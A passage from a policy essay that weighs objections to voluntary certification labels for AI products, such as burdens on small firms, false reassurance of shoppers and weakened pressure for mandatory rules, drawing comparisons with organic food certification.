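Certification could favour large firms. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to manage even a basic audit might decide not to launch products. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues implemented certification standards more fully because they had the resources. Organic law exempts very small sellers, and a federal programme covers part of the cost of certification. An exemption would be risky for AI because a company with five employees can reach millions of people. Sharing costs is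 the better model, and a common fund would do this if companies paid a levy based on their revenue.

For consumer products, the most serious objection is that a label may falsely reassure shoppers. Fischer and colleagues draw on a theory of persuasion in which a label may either prompt people to think harder about a product or give them a shortcut. Most shoppers in a hurry will probably take the shortcut and assume that a certified toy is safe in every way. Defenders can argue that shoppers already see the word "safe" on AI products that nobody independent has tested. But a certified claim helps only if it replaces those claims, because appearing next to them may make them more believable. The agency should therefore test the wording on ordinary shoppers before allowing it on toys.

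Buyers might also ignore the label. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that price, speed and convenience often matter more to buyers, and want governments, insurers and investors to use certificates in their own decisions. This would work better for business software than for toys, because insurers usually play no part in parents' choice of toys.

Legislators might treat a voluntary label as a reason not to pass mandatory rules. Cihon and colleagues report that mandatory certification programmes achieve higher compliance, although voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. A label also has no influence on a developer that is not trying to sell anything. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a company that does not prioritise releasing products.

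Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer that the law can set a minimum while certification rewards companies that exceed it, and that certification can start before legislators act. The first point holds for organic food, because the EPA limits pesticide residues on conventional food too. An AI statute could likewise state that a certificate does not exempt a company from other laws. Brundage and colleagues warn that almost everyone would be worse off if developers received broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits.

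Such a clause would not stop a legislator from citing the label as a reason to vote against mandatory tests. This matters most for catastrophic risks, which endanger people who never chose the product. For those risks, Congress should pass mandatory rules before it creates a label.
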